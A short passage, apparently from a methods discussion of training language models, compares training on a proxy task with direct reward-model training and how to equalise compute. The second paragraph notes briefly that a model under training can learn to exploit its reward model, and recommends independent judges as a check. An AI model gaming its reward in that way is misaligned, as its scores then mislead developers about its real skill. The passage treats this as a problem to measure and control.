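Comparing the proxy with direct training is the most demanding test and the one that matters most for a developer's budget. Yin and colleagues offer an example to follow, although they ran no random-reward control. Their runs used equal numbers of prompts and steps but not quite equal compute, because a reward model needs far more processing than a program that compares two numbers. A strict comparison would count the resources used for scoring and for making the tasks.

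For a skill like conversation, direct training means using a reward model on ordinary requests. The reward model is itself a proxy that the model being trained can learn to exploit, so the direct run needs the same independent judges as the others. Another useful run mixes the proxy task with direct training, because developers usually combine the two. If the mixture does no better than direct training alone, the proxy adds nothing for that model, even if it greatly raised the score of an untrained one.
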